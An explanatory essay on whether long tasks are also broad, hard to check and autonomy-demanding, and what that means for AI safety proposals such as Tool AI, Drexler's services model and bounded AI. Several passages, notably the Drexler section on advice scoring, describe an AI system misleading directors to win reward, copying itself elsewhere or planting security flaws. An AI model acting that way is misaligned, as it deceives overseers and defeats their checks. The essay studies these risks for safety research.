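# Do Verifiability, Breadth and Autonomy Go Together in Real Tasks?

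## Three properties of a task and why their correlation matters

Tasks differ in how easily a second person can check the result, how many skills they require, and how much they leave to the judgement of whoever does them. A clerk who copies figures from paper invoices into a ledger needs one skill and decides almost nothing, and a colleague can compare the ledger with the invoices in minutes. A hospital director needs many skills, makes decisions that nobody approves beforehand, and may wait years to learn whether they were good. Most work may lie on a line between these two jobs, so that long tasks are usually also broad and hard to check, but this is an empirical question. The answer matters for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, because some of its proposals depend on systems that do limited jobs and whose work people check closely.

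*Verifiability* is how easily and reliably someone other than the doer can tell whether a task was done well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing work to AI agents, defines it in nearly the same way and puts mathematical proofs near the top of the scale and open-ended research near the bottom. A verifiable task can still be hard to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve but almost no time to check.

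*Breadth* covers how many kinds of knowledge and skill a task needs, and how much its instances differ from one another. A task can be broad in only one of these ways. A translator, for example, uses much the same skills every day on texts that never repeat. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used language models to score nearly 18,000 task descriptions from O\*NET, the United States database of occupations. It merged both parts of breadth into one scale, which runs from structurally identical instances to instances that are each unique.

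*Required autonomy* is how many consequential decisions the doer must make without a person deciding or approving them. A mathematician may try thirty approaches to a proof without making a consequential decision, because a failed approach only wastes time. Hiring the wrong person is consequential because it changes something in the world. The closest scale that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use counts how many decisions must be made in sequence, each depending on the last. It is an imperfect stand-in, since a supervisor might approve every step of a long sequence.

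### The same four tasks on each property

Proving a stated theorem is at the easy end of all three properties. Cunningham (2025) notes in *LLM verification* that mathematicians already run AI-written proofs through Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, but that takes far less work than the proof. Most theorems draw on one branch of mathematics, and the statement sets the goal.

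Fixing a bug that has a failing test comes close behind. The test is a small program that reports an error now and should stop reporting it after the repair. In a real example from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a skilled person takes about nine minutes to find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. The check is a little weaker than Lean's because a test covers only the cases its writer thought of, so a repair can pass and still break something else.

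A reader of a market strategy can check whether the figures add up and the sources exist, but not whether customers will buy. The writer needs to know about prices, competitors, law and the firm's own production. The task requires moderate autonomy because the writer chooses what to assume and leave out, but the firm's managers decide whether to act on the document.

Running a small company for a year involves hiring, contracts, tax, pricing and quarrels among staff, and many of the decisions cannot wait for an owner's approval. The year-end accounts are quick to read, but they are poor evidence of good management because profit depends on luck as well as skill, and a good year can hide a neglected machine or a customer who is about to leave.

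| Task | Verifiability | Breadth | Required autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem | Very high | Low | Low |
| Fix a bug with a failing test | High | Low | Low |
| Write a market strategy | Low | High | Middling |
| Run a small company for a year | Low, and late | Very high | Very high |

The theorem and the bug belong to what the following sections call the *narrow checkable class*, the tasks that are verifiable, narrow and low in required autonomy. The four tasks fit the pattern because they are textbook cases, but some other tasks do not. A logo takes one designer a short time, yet Tomašev and colleagues use it as their example of a task whose success is a matter of preference, which no objective test can settle. Conversely, Wei points out that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but checking that it works is quick. Checking that it is secure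 is not quick. The disagreement is over how common such exceptions are and whether they include the tasks that matter most.

### Four confusions to avoid

Task length means the time a skilled person needs, and it does not directly measure how many decisions that person makes alone. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, bases its best-known statistic on human time. This is the *time horizon*, the task length at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects the common reading that a system with a five-hour horizon can work unsupervised for five hours. It also treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. METR (2026) asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could carry out a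 three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with none. METR's tasks cannot settle this because they involve no back-and-forth with a human. In the example of the year-long company, an owner who approves every hire and every contract removes most of the required autonomy, but the task still takes a year. An ambulance dispatcher with ten seconds to choose a vehicle has a very short task and decides alone.

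Even a task's length depends on which skilled person does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a small set of METR's own code repairs.

*Granted autonomy* is how much discretion users give an AI system, and it can exceed what the task requires. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude rate almost a million actions by AI agents for independence on a scale from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6, and deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8. Sending a reminder requires hardly any decisions, so it most likely scores high because nobody sees a need to watch. Users can also give an agent very different amounts of freedom on the same task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent handling one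 request, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy, at five levels of user involvement. What an agent could do alone is a third quantity. In the scheme of *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), it informs but does not determine how much autonomy an organisation allows. Granted autonomy matters for safety because people can only raise it by directing and overseeing the system less, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). But it is weak evidence about the tasks themselves, because records of what users let agents do also reflect trust, habit and default settings.

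A reviewer can verify work by inspecting the output, as with a proof, or by waiting for the outcome, as with a company's first year. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink score whether a task leaves a concrete product that someone can grade, and separately how soon and how specifically feedback arrives. A market strategy would score well on the first measure and badly on the second, because someone can grade the document right away but the sales that show whether it worked come a year later. Unlike inspection, waiting mixes the doer's skill with chance, and the harm may be beyond repair by the time the outcome is known. Software is unusual in that people can run and test it before release. Anthropic notes that verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort.

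Finally, a narrow task does not need a narrow system. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes narrow AI as a system, such as a chess program, that developers train for one task or a small family of tasks and must retrain for anything else. A general-purpose language model can also fix the bug with the failing test. Some classifications of AI systems encourage confusion between the breadth of a task and the breadth of a system. The review *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that levels of autonomy rise with levels of generality in a well-known scheme by Morris and colleagues. That pattern describes systems as people build and describe them, and it does not imply that tasks requiring more autonomy are also broader.

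### What a correlation can and cannot show

A correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely two quantities move together. For each task, we measure how far above or below the average it is on each property, in standard deviations (the typical distance from the average), and multiply the two results. The coefficient is the average of these products over all tasks. If long tasks are mostly less checkable than average and short tasks mostly more so, the products are mostly negative and the coefficient approaches −1. If length and checkability have no straight-line relationship, it is near 0.

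Even a strong correlation leaves exceptions. Suppose task length and verifiability follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation *r*. The share of the longer half of tasks that falls in the more checkable half is then 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. This share is a half when *r* is 0, a third when *r* is −0.5, and about a fifth when *r* is −0.8. If all three properties were unrelated, one task in eight would fall in the easier half on all three. If ease on each property correlated at 0.5 with ease on each of the others, one in four would. So when the properties go together, the class of narrow, checkable tasks is larger, but if length is one of the correlated properties, few of those tasks are long.

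The coefficient also depends on which tasks go into the calculation. "All paid work" includes laying bricks and washing dishes, which "digital work" leaves out. Benchmarks contain only tasks their makers could score. *Strategic tasks*, meaning those whose completion would materially reduce catastrophic risk from AI, may be a few dozen kinds of work that are nothing like the average job. The choice of tasks can change the coefficient substantially. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink built an index of how feasible it would be to train an AI system on each occupation's tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by making attempts and receiving scores. They compared it with an older index of whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. The two indices correlated at 0.912 across all tasks, but at 0.379 after the researchers dropped tasks that need a body. Much of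 the higher correlation came from jobs such as stonemasonry and dishwashing, which score at or near the bottom of both indices.

Leaving out part of the range can also hide a relationship that exists, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. Take nine imaginary tasks, with verifiability scored out of ten:

| Task length | Scores of the three tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | 9, 8, 7 | 8 |
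| A day | 8, 4, 3 | 5 |
| A month | 8, 2, 2 | 4 |

If hour, day and month count as equal steps, the correlation between length and verifiability is −0.60. A benchmark maker who needs automatic scoring might discard every task with a verifiability score below 7. All three hour-long tasks would remain, but only one day-long task and one month-long task. The average verifiability would then be 8 at every length, so the correlation would be zero. Someone who saw only the benchmark would conclude that month-long work is as easy to check as hour-long work, because they wouldn't see the two month-long tasks that were discarded.

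The 170 tasks that Kwa and colleagues used run from one second to 30 hours, and a program scores all of them. Their paper also draws on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs whose makers kept only those that were well specified and automatically checkable. Such collections can show how AI success falls as checkable tasks get longer, but not how checkability changes with length, because selecting the tasks removed nearly all the variation in checkability. METR, which ran the study, says that most jobs involve other people and measures of success that no algorithm can score.

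### What turns on the answer

Whether verifiability, breadth and required autonomy go together in tasks matters for plans like the one in Aguirre's essay. He argues that governments should prevent developers from building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and that developers should instead build "Tool AI", meaning capable systems that lack the full combination and stay under human control. He expects such tools to transform medicine and speed up science. His three properties describe systems rather than tasks, but the properties of tasks determine how much a bounded system can accomplish. Someone who restricts an AI system to narrow work, withholds consequential decisions from it and checks everything it produces can use it fully only on narrow, checkable tasks.

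If the properties go together, that class consists mostly of short jobs. Bounded systems could then prove lemmas, repair code and reconcile accounts in large numbers, but people would still have to choose the goals, combine the pieces and judge the whole. Anyone proposing a safety plan built on such systems would have to show either that the strategic tasks it needs are exceptions or that people can assemble them from small checkable parts. If the properties don't go together, the plan has more options. A developer could have a system work for a month on one narrow problem, such as proving that a piece of security software lacks a certain kind of flaw, and check the result automatically.

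A plan that needs only a few strategic tasks depends on the properties of those tasks, so it can work even if the correlation across all work is strong, or fail even if it is weak. The overall correlation matters more for whether companies would accept the limits. Aguirre attributes much of the race towards general and autonomous systems to the money that firms expect from replacing human labour. A firm that keeps to bounded systems would lose most of that money to competitors that do not if most valuable work is broad and full of unsupervised decisions, but it would lose less if much of that work is narrow and checkable.

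## The case that long tasks are also broad and hard to check

There are good reasons to expect long tasks to be broad, hard to check and full of unsupervised decisions, though nobody has proved that they must be. For example, a company might spend a year testing a new migraine tablet on patients and put one manager, either a person or an AI system, in charge of the whole programme.

### A year-long drug programme

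The company learns whether the tablet works only at the end, when statisticians compare the patients who took it with patients who took a dummy pill. A reviewer who reads the plan in January can catch arithmetic mistakes but can't tell whether the dose is right. The trial gives one result for hundreds of choices. If it fails, the cause may be the molecule, the dose, the selection of patients or bad luck, and the company can't run the year again with one choice changed. It also can't judge the manager from a handful of such results. Suppose one manager's programmes succeed 60% of the time and another's 50%. An observer would need nearly 400 programmes from each to have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual 5% significance level. Someone who repairs small software bugs could supply that many results in a year or two.

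The instructions also get longer as the task grows. A page is enough for someone who orders the packaging, but the plan for the whole trial has to state which patients may join, what counts as a migraine, and what to do when a patient forgets a dose or takes another painkiller. The right instructions often depend on what has happened so far. If each month can turn out in three ways that call for different instructions, a complete plan for one month has three branches, and a complete plan for twelve months has 3¹², or 531,441. Nobody writes such a plan, so the company states a goal and some general rules and leaves the rest to the manager. A reviewer therefore has no full list of requirements to check the work against.

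New stages require new skills. Chemists make tablets of consistent strength, doctors recruit and monitor the patients, lawyers deal with the regulator, and statisticians analyse the results. The manager must also understand how the stages affect one another, because a delay in making tablets can leave recruited patients without any.

Over a year, things also happen that no instruction covers, such as a hospital dropping out or several patients reporting the same odd symptom. If each week independently has a 5% chance of such an event, a one-week task has a 95% chance of avoiding one, while a 52-week task has a chance of 0.95⁵², or about 7%. When the decision about how to respond can't wait for the owners, the manager makes it alone. The event also leaves the written plan out of date, which makes the manager's work harder to check.

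### Competition and autonomy

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern considers a more limited use of AI in drug research. A developer trains a system on chemical structures, labelled by whether they became useful drugs, and the system picks out promising new ones. Doctors then run the trials and decide what to give patients. Gwern calls this a Tool AI because the system only supplies answers and people carry out every action. Aguirre uses the term more broadly. Gwern argues that such tools will lose to *Agent AIs*, which act for themselves.

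One reason is speed, because if people account for a share *s* of the time a process takes, no improvement to the rest can make the process more than 1/*s* times faster. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a human overseer who causes half the delay means trading can become at most twice as fast. He adds that people want results rather than advice, just as a driver who asks for a route would rather be at the destination without driving. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, players at first chose most of the moves themselves. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

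His other reason is that agents learn better. A system that can choose which data to collect next needs less data, just as a medical trial that researchers analyse as results come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial needs. An agent can also behave like a tool by taking no actions, so he argues that with enough training to learn when not to act, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

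Later writers make similar arguments. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies build agents because their users want them. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls Tool AI an unstable proposal because anyone can ask a tool for the best action and add a simple loop that carries it out.

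These arguments are mostly about granted autonomy, and don't show that the work requires unsupervised decisions or is hard to check. Choosing which data to study next is usually not consequential. Stopping a trial early is, but a committee can approve it. The argument from speed also applies better to fast work than to long work. A trader loses money while waiting a second for approval, but the migraine programme has to wait for patients' bodies to respond, so removing a few days of approvals would save little. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. Eric Drexler, whose 2019 report Gwern lists as further reading, expects narrow tools to win economically despite that pressure.

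### How METR's tests differ from real work

Kwa and colleagues at METR list five systematic differences between their test tasks and real ones. The migraine programme has all five features that the test tasks lack.

| METR's test tasks | The migraine programme |
|---|---|
| A program computes the score | Experts judge whether the evidence is convincing |
| No other agents take part | Hospitals, regulators and rival firms pursue their own aims |
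| Resources are seldom tight | Money and willing patients can run out |
| Single mistakes are rarely costly | One dosing error can end the programme |
| Surroundings stay the same unless the agent changes them | Rules and competing treatments change during the year |

Kwa and colleagues note that automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take, which tends to make a task less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgements. Their tasks also require much less background knowledge than an average task in the middle of a larger project. A programmer who maintains a piece of software, for example, knows the employer's priorities and uses them to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair.

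When a single mistake can have serious consequences, whoever does the task has to be reliable, and reliability matters more when nobody can check the result. METR wrote in a January 2026 note that some tasks that are hard to verify and require high reliability are worth automating only if the AI system succeeds at least 98% of the time. If a system succeeds on half of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, a user with a perfect check can keep trying until one passes, with a 98.4% chance of success within six attempts. Without a check, the user doesn't know which attempt to keep. In practice, repeated attempts help less than this. METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

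Critics have used the list to challenge METR's best-known chart, which plots rising time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites the list as evidence that many of the tasks are extremely unrealistic. In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Adam Scholl doubts that anyone can extrapolate from such tasks to the point where AI systems could automate AI research or cause a catastrophe.

The list is weaker evidence about length, because it compares test tasks with real tasks rather than long real tasks with short ones. Many short real tasks have the same features. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Anson Ho asks why people still write their own emails if AI systems can do hour-long tasks. He went through emails he had received and found that a system would have needed to know what two people said in an earlier conversation, or whether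 he wanted a certain job. An email takes minutes to write, so the length of the task does not explain why it depends on unwritten knowledge.

Ho also argues that a long task is more than a string of short ones. Otherwise, a system that could do every one-second task could do all the work in the economy, which he calls absurd. He says each part of a long task depends on the context of the others, and when the whole succeeds or fails, it is hard to tell which part was responsible.

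METR comes closest to a claim about length in its January note, which says that most months-long tasks people do require collaboration, whereas all the tasks in its suite are self-contained. This is plausible, but METR has no months-long tasks to test it on. METR warns on its time horizon page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says it needs to design longer ones. METR has also rated its tasks for messiness, a count of features like those in the table, but the tasks are far shorter than the migraine programme.

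### When checking is harder than doing

Many plans for supervising AI systems rely on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, states this as a general principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He accepts that people would struggle to evaluate a large body of AI-written code, because it might contain many subtle bugs. But if a second system points to a possible bug, confirming it is much easier for a person than finding it.

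John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. He thinks the belief comes from a biased sample. People who hold it often have in mind NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in this class are much harder to solve than to check, but that isn't evidence about problems outside it. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

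A reviewer can often avoid this difficulty by rejecting any program that doesn't obviously stop and asking for a simpler one. The example therefore shows that arbitrary work can be impossible to check, but not that work designed to be checked is hard to check. An author who wants to deceive the reviewer may still write a program that only looks simple. It is also hard to check that something can never happen. To show that a program is secure, for example, someone must rule out every attack, while a single successful attack proves that it is insecure. Leike's second system makes it easier to confirm the flaws it finds, but it doesn't show that none are left.

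In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth takes Paul Christiano, a fellow alignment researcher, to believe that verifying solutions is generally easy. If that were true, people could delegate almost any work, because they would recognise and refuse bad results. Wentworth doubts it, citing the ordinary goods in his own house. A shopper can see a chair's colour and price at once but may not notice that it will cause back pain, so manufacturers have less reason to prevent that problem.

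Wentworth's argument doesn't depend on how long the work took. If he is right, short tasks can also have important properties that are hard to check. Length makes the problem worse mainly because a larger product has more places where a flaw can go unnoticed.

### Yudkowsky's claim about decisive tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, makes a stronger claim about checking, but only for a small class of tasks. These are *pivotal acts*, which prevent anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. He illustrates the power such an act would take with the example of destroying all GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, though he does not recommend it. He thinks building only a weak, safe system would not be enough, because another developer would soon build a stronger and more dangerous one.

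He then argues that people could not check a pivotal act before carrying it out. If people can't already perform the act, the AI system's plan must use facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't work out all of its effects from their own knowledge. A system whose plans they could follow completely would be much weaker than people in that field, and so unable to help. He concludes that no output of an advanced AI system is both checkable by people and sufficient to save the world.

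In some fields, people can check work they could not have produced, as mathematicians do with proofs. But a proof follows fixed rules, whereas Yudkowsky has in mind plans that take effect in the real world, which people only partly understand. Elsewhere in the list, he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who could not tell from it why the air comes out cold.

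That person could still switch the machine on and feel the air. The company learns whether its tablet works in the same way, so Yudkowsky needs a separate argument to rule out this kind of check. He says that if a dangerously capable system turns out to be hostile, everyone dies and nobody gets a second attempt. Developers also could not train a system through a thousand failed attempts to destroy all GPUs, because other people would notice. His conclusion therefore assumes that people can neither inspect the plan well enough nor safely wait for the outcome. It also assumes that a single decisive act is needed. Christiano disputes this last assumption in a reply to the list, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger through smaller contributions.

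### A tendency and not a law

The migraine programme shows how length can make a task broad and hard to check, but length is only part of the cause. If the weekly chance of an unforeseen event were 0.1% instead of 5%, a 52-week task would have a 95% chance of having none, the same as a one-week task at the higher rate. A year in stable surroundings may therefore require no more unplanned decisions than a week in unstable ones. The branches of a plan also multiply much more slowly if most of them call for the same response.

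Later stages of a task require new skills only if they differ from the earlier ones. A crew digging a tunnel through uniform rock may repeat the same work for a year, and a surveyor can measure its progress every day. Late outcomes result more from delays in the world than from hours of labour. A forester can plant a hillside in a week and wait decades to learn whether they chose the right trees.

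The strength of the tendency also depends on what counts as one task. METR excludes work that people could easily divide among themselves. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This definition leaves out many long jobs that are narrow and easy to check, such as a clerk's year of copying invoices. Counting those jobs as long tasks would weaken the correlation.

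Even long tasks that cannot be split may be narrow. Epoch AI cites a rough estimate that, if researchers had measured time horizons on chess, the systems of the early 1990s would have seemed able to do tasks lasting hours or days. Playing chess well can take long thought, but the rules are fixed and the winner is clear. Wei's example of building a website like Instagram is a different exception, because the work is long and broad but much of it is easy to check.

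Yudkowsky's claim could be true even if the correlation across ordinary work were weak, because pivotal acts are not a random sample of tasks. He describes them as tasks that people can't do themselves, and he thinks this is why they are hard to check.

Someone who disputes the claim about all work has to find many long tasks that are narrow and checkable. Someone who disputes Yudkowsky's claim only has to find one checkable output that would be decisive, or show that smaller contributions can together make a decisive act unnecessary.

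## The case that many valuable tasks stay narrow and checkable

The migraine programme was broad and hard to check partly because one manager ran all of it. Eric Drexler, an engineer who studies the long-term effects of technology, doubts that anyone needs to give an AI system a job like that. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each delivering a limited result with limited resources in a limited time.

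### Research as a chain of services

Drexler uses translation as his model of a service. The system receives a text, returns a translation, and is then finished. A very good translation system might know a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, because texts mention them, but would use that knowledge only to translate. Drexler argues that developers who optimise such a system for quality and efficiency will remove any computation that serves another purpose. Translation therefore requires broad knowledge but hardly any autonomy. His argument is mainly that a task can require breadth without autonomy, which is a weaker claim than saying that valuable tasks are narrow.

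He then applies the idea to research and development. In AI, researchers produce components such as training methods, developers assemble them into working systems, and users apply the systems to get results. Each stage ends in a product that people can score. The tasks within the stages, such as designing a chip or building a benchmark, are only loosely connected, and none requires a system that can do everything. One of the services is developing new services, so the whole collection could eventually do any task, although no single system in it could.

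Engineering design can be divided among several systems. Suppose a town needs a new water pump. One system discusses the request with the town's engineers and writes a rough description. A second turns the description into a technical specification, asking the engineers about anything unclear. A third produces candidate designs, simulates each one and scores it against the specification. The engineers compare the best designs and decide which to build. Drexler points out that human design teams already divide their work this way.

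Drexler makes the same argument about medicine. Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody would treat cancer research as one task, because it consists of many different activities, including experiments, data analysis, project management and clinical trials. Laws and institutional rules also require human oversight of the most sensitive parts, such as experiments on patients. In the migraine programme, separate systems could propose doses, draft the trial plan and analyse the results, while doctors, regulators and the company's directors kept the decisions that affect patients and money.

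Paul Christiano expects early powerful systems to work in a similar way. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Yudkowsky's list, he predicts that developers will train them on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine their abilities in large projects that will at first involve many people. Neither writer shows that most long work can be divided like this without losing something important, and experiments are needed to find out whether it can.

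Four years after the report, in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. A single language model can translate, write code and analyse data, so these services no longer need separate systems. Drexler's model still applies if people give the system one bounded job at a time, but nothing in it guarantees that they will. He also accepts in the retrospective that dangerous agents could emerge with relative ease.

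### Advice without action

Much of the autonomy in a long task comes from combining planning and execution. Drexler would have AI systems propose plans and people choose among them. A system can still control events by manipulating whoever takes its advice, and he thinks this danger depends on how developers score the advice.

Suppose a system can recommend one of two plans to a firm. Plan A would earn £10 million, but there is only a 30% chance that the directors will accept it. Plan B would earn £6 million and has a 90% chance of being accepted. If developers reward the system for what the firm actually earns, recommending Plan A yields £3 million on average and Plan B £5.4 million, so the system gets more reward for recommending the less profitable plan. It gets even more by misleading the directors about the risks of Plan A. If developers instead reward it for what a plan would earn *given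 that the directors adopt it*, Plan A scores 10 and Plan B scores 6, and persuading the directors doesn't raise either score.

The weak point is that a developer sees results only for plans that clients adopt and has to estimate the rest, so a system could still gain by exploiting errors in the estimates. A separate problem, which Drexler himself raises, is that if developers compete for customers, the systems that give the most appealing advice may drive out those that give the best.

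He accepts that people will hand over some decisions entirely, such as those in missile defence and high-frequency trading, which are too fast for human approval. But he thinks that quality matters more than speed in strategy, and that a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options. People can also decide in advance how to respond to an emergency. American officials spent decades planning a nuclear response that would be very fast. The directors of the migraine programme could likewise agree in January which side effects would stop the trial.

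Advance approval covers only events that someone anticipated. Drexler thinks it unlikely that people will often face a profound surprise that also demands an immediate, large-scale change of strategy. This is plausible for a drug company, which can usually tolerate a week's delay, but less plausible for someone defending a computer network during an attack.

### How much a limited system could do

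Aguirre reaches a similar position by asking which systems are dangerous. He defines autonomy as how independently a system acts, generality as how wide its scope is and how well it adapts, and intelligence as how competent it is at cognitive tasks. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he considers systems least troublesome when only one of the three is high. The table also includes a system with two high and the combination he wants to forbid.

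| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding program | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Low | Low | High |
| Expert system that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Full artificial general intelligence | High | High | High |

Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre says they will take major effort to manage. When a system acts by itself, he wants a guarantee that limits what it can do, stated as a probability of failure with a reason to believe it. Engineers already publish such figures in other safety-critical fields. For AI, he hopes for mathematical proofs, which now work only for short programs and simple properties.

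He thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" without the full combination. Some of the most capable systems, including those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are already much narrower than a chatbot. He argues that physicists do not need an artificial physicist, because human physicists already exist and would do better work with better tools. The argument is strongest where one difficult step holds experts up. It is weaker where experts are scarce, since a hospital without a radiologist gains little from a tool that only a radiologist can use.

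Two of his footnotes weaken the case further. In one, he admits that pushing any of the properties very far tends to raise the others, and that an extremely capable general system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. The other is about self-driving cars. Driving is nominally one narrow task, and a fairly small system can do it with fair reliability. But to be safe enough for public roads, the system needs extensive knowledge of the world, because unusual situations keep occurring. A task that is usually narrow can therefore require broad knowledge in the situations where mistakes kill people.

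In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz tries to turn this kind of limit into a design rule. A developer would choose a domain and build a system capable enough to be very useful there, but without the other abilities that would make it dangerous. People would also have to be able to interrupt it before any harm became serious. Mateusz calls the range between too weak and too dangerous the "Goldilocks Zone".

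One of the post's examples is an AI laboratory assistant that searches the literature for possible drugs and tests them on cells or on organoids, small lumps of tissue grown to resemble organs. A person or a conventional computer program judges the safety of every experiment before it starts. The assistant must understand chemistry and be able to design experiments, but it must not be good at persuasion or know enough about computers to copy itself elsewhere. Trials on animals and people come later and involve much more human deliberation.

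This looks feasible for drug research because a chemist doesn't need to be persuasive. It is more doubtful for an assistant that writes software, which should program well but be unable to introduce security flaws deliberately. A programmer who knows how to prevent such flaws generally knows how to create them. Mateusz recognises this difficulty and calls domains high-risk when the useful abilities are hard to separate from the harmful ones.

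The evidence that developers can separate abilities comes from the uneven performance of models around the start of 2025. OpenAI's o1, for example, could answer doctoral-level science questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. The post does not settle how long such gaps will last or whether the zone exists. It rules out handing over AI safety research as a whole, because people do not yet understand the field well enough to set the limits, but it allows handing over subtasks whose results people can reliably check.

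### Why a final check can stay cheap

If a system delivers a limited result, people can often check it without reviewing the work behind it. A mathematician may fill ten notebooks with failed attempts before finding a proof, but a program such as Lean checks only the final version. The effort of checking depends on the size of the result, not on how long it took to find. Software tests have the same advantage. A repair that took a month of investigation may change two lines, and the test runs as quickly as it would if the repair had taken an hour. Longer projects often deliver larger results, so they can take more effort to check, but they don't have to.

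A weather forecast is checkable for a different reason, because anyone can wait and see whether it rains. Meteorologists can score a forecast by counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, then squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain and reports 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. New results also come in every day from thousands of places. A year of forecasts therefore provides ample evidence about the forecaster, while the migraine programme produces only one result in that time.

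Drexler's design method relies on this kind of quick scoring, since a system can produce thousands of candidates and show people only the best. That works only if the check is also accurate. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is good, and the check passes every good candidate and 1% of the bad ones. Out of a thousand, one good candidate and about ten bad ones will pass, so a design that passes has only about one chance in eleven of being good. Lean almost never passes a false proof, so a huge search is safe. A simulation of a pump or a drug makes more mistakes, and a larger search finds more of them. Mateusz lists this among the dangers of the laboratory assistant, and suggests keeping the search close to drugs that people have already tested.

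Christiano makes the much more general claim that in virtually every field of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation". He says practical experience contradicts Yudkowsky's view that people could not check the decisive work of an advanced AI system, and calls that view probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He gives no examples and says his list of disagreements is mostly stated without argument, so his claim is the testimony of an experienced researcher rather than a demonstration.

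Even if he is right that checking is easier than producing, checking can still take a long time. If it takes a twentieth of the effort, an expert can check a week's work in two hours, but ten years' work takes six months. His claim is therefore compatible with the view that longer work takes more effort to check. If he is right, though, a small number of careful people could supervise much more research than they could do themselves.

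### AlphaFold and its blind test

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the favourite example of a narrow scientific system. Aguirre lists it as narrow AI, and Mateusz calls it a proof of concept for bounded AI. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The shape helps biologists explain what the protein does, but finding it by experiment often takes months and sometimes years.

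The decisive check came in 2020 from CASP, a contest that structural biologists have held every two years since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins that have unpublished shapes, including some that the laboratories are still about to work out. Competing teams predict the shapes from the proteins' sequences, and independent assessors compare each prediction with the experimental result.

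The main score runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted shape over the real one as closely as possible and calculates the percentage of amino acids that lie within one ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their true positions. It does the same for two, four and eight ångströms, then averages the four percentages. For example, percentages of 70, 90, 98 and 100 give a score of 89.5. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results.

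Comparing a predicted protein structure with the measured one takes a computer very little time, however long DeepMind spent developing AlphaFold. The measured structures were expensive to produce, but laboratories had already paid for them for their own reasons. Experimenters had also supplied the training data, about 170,000 known structures from a public archive that biologists had been filling since the 1970s. Aguirre puts the computation used to train AlphaFold at a hundred-thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4.

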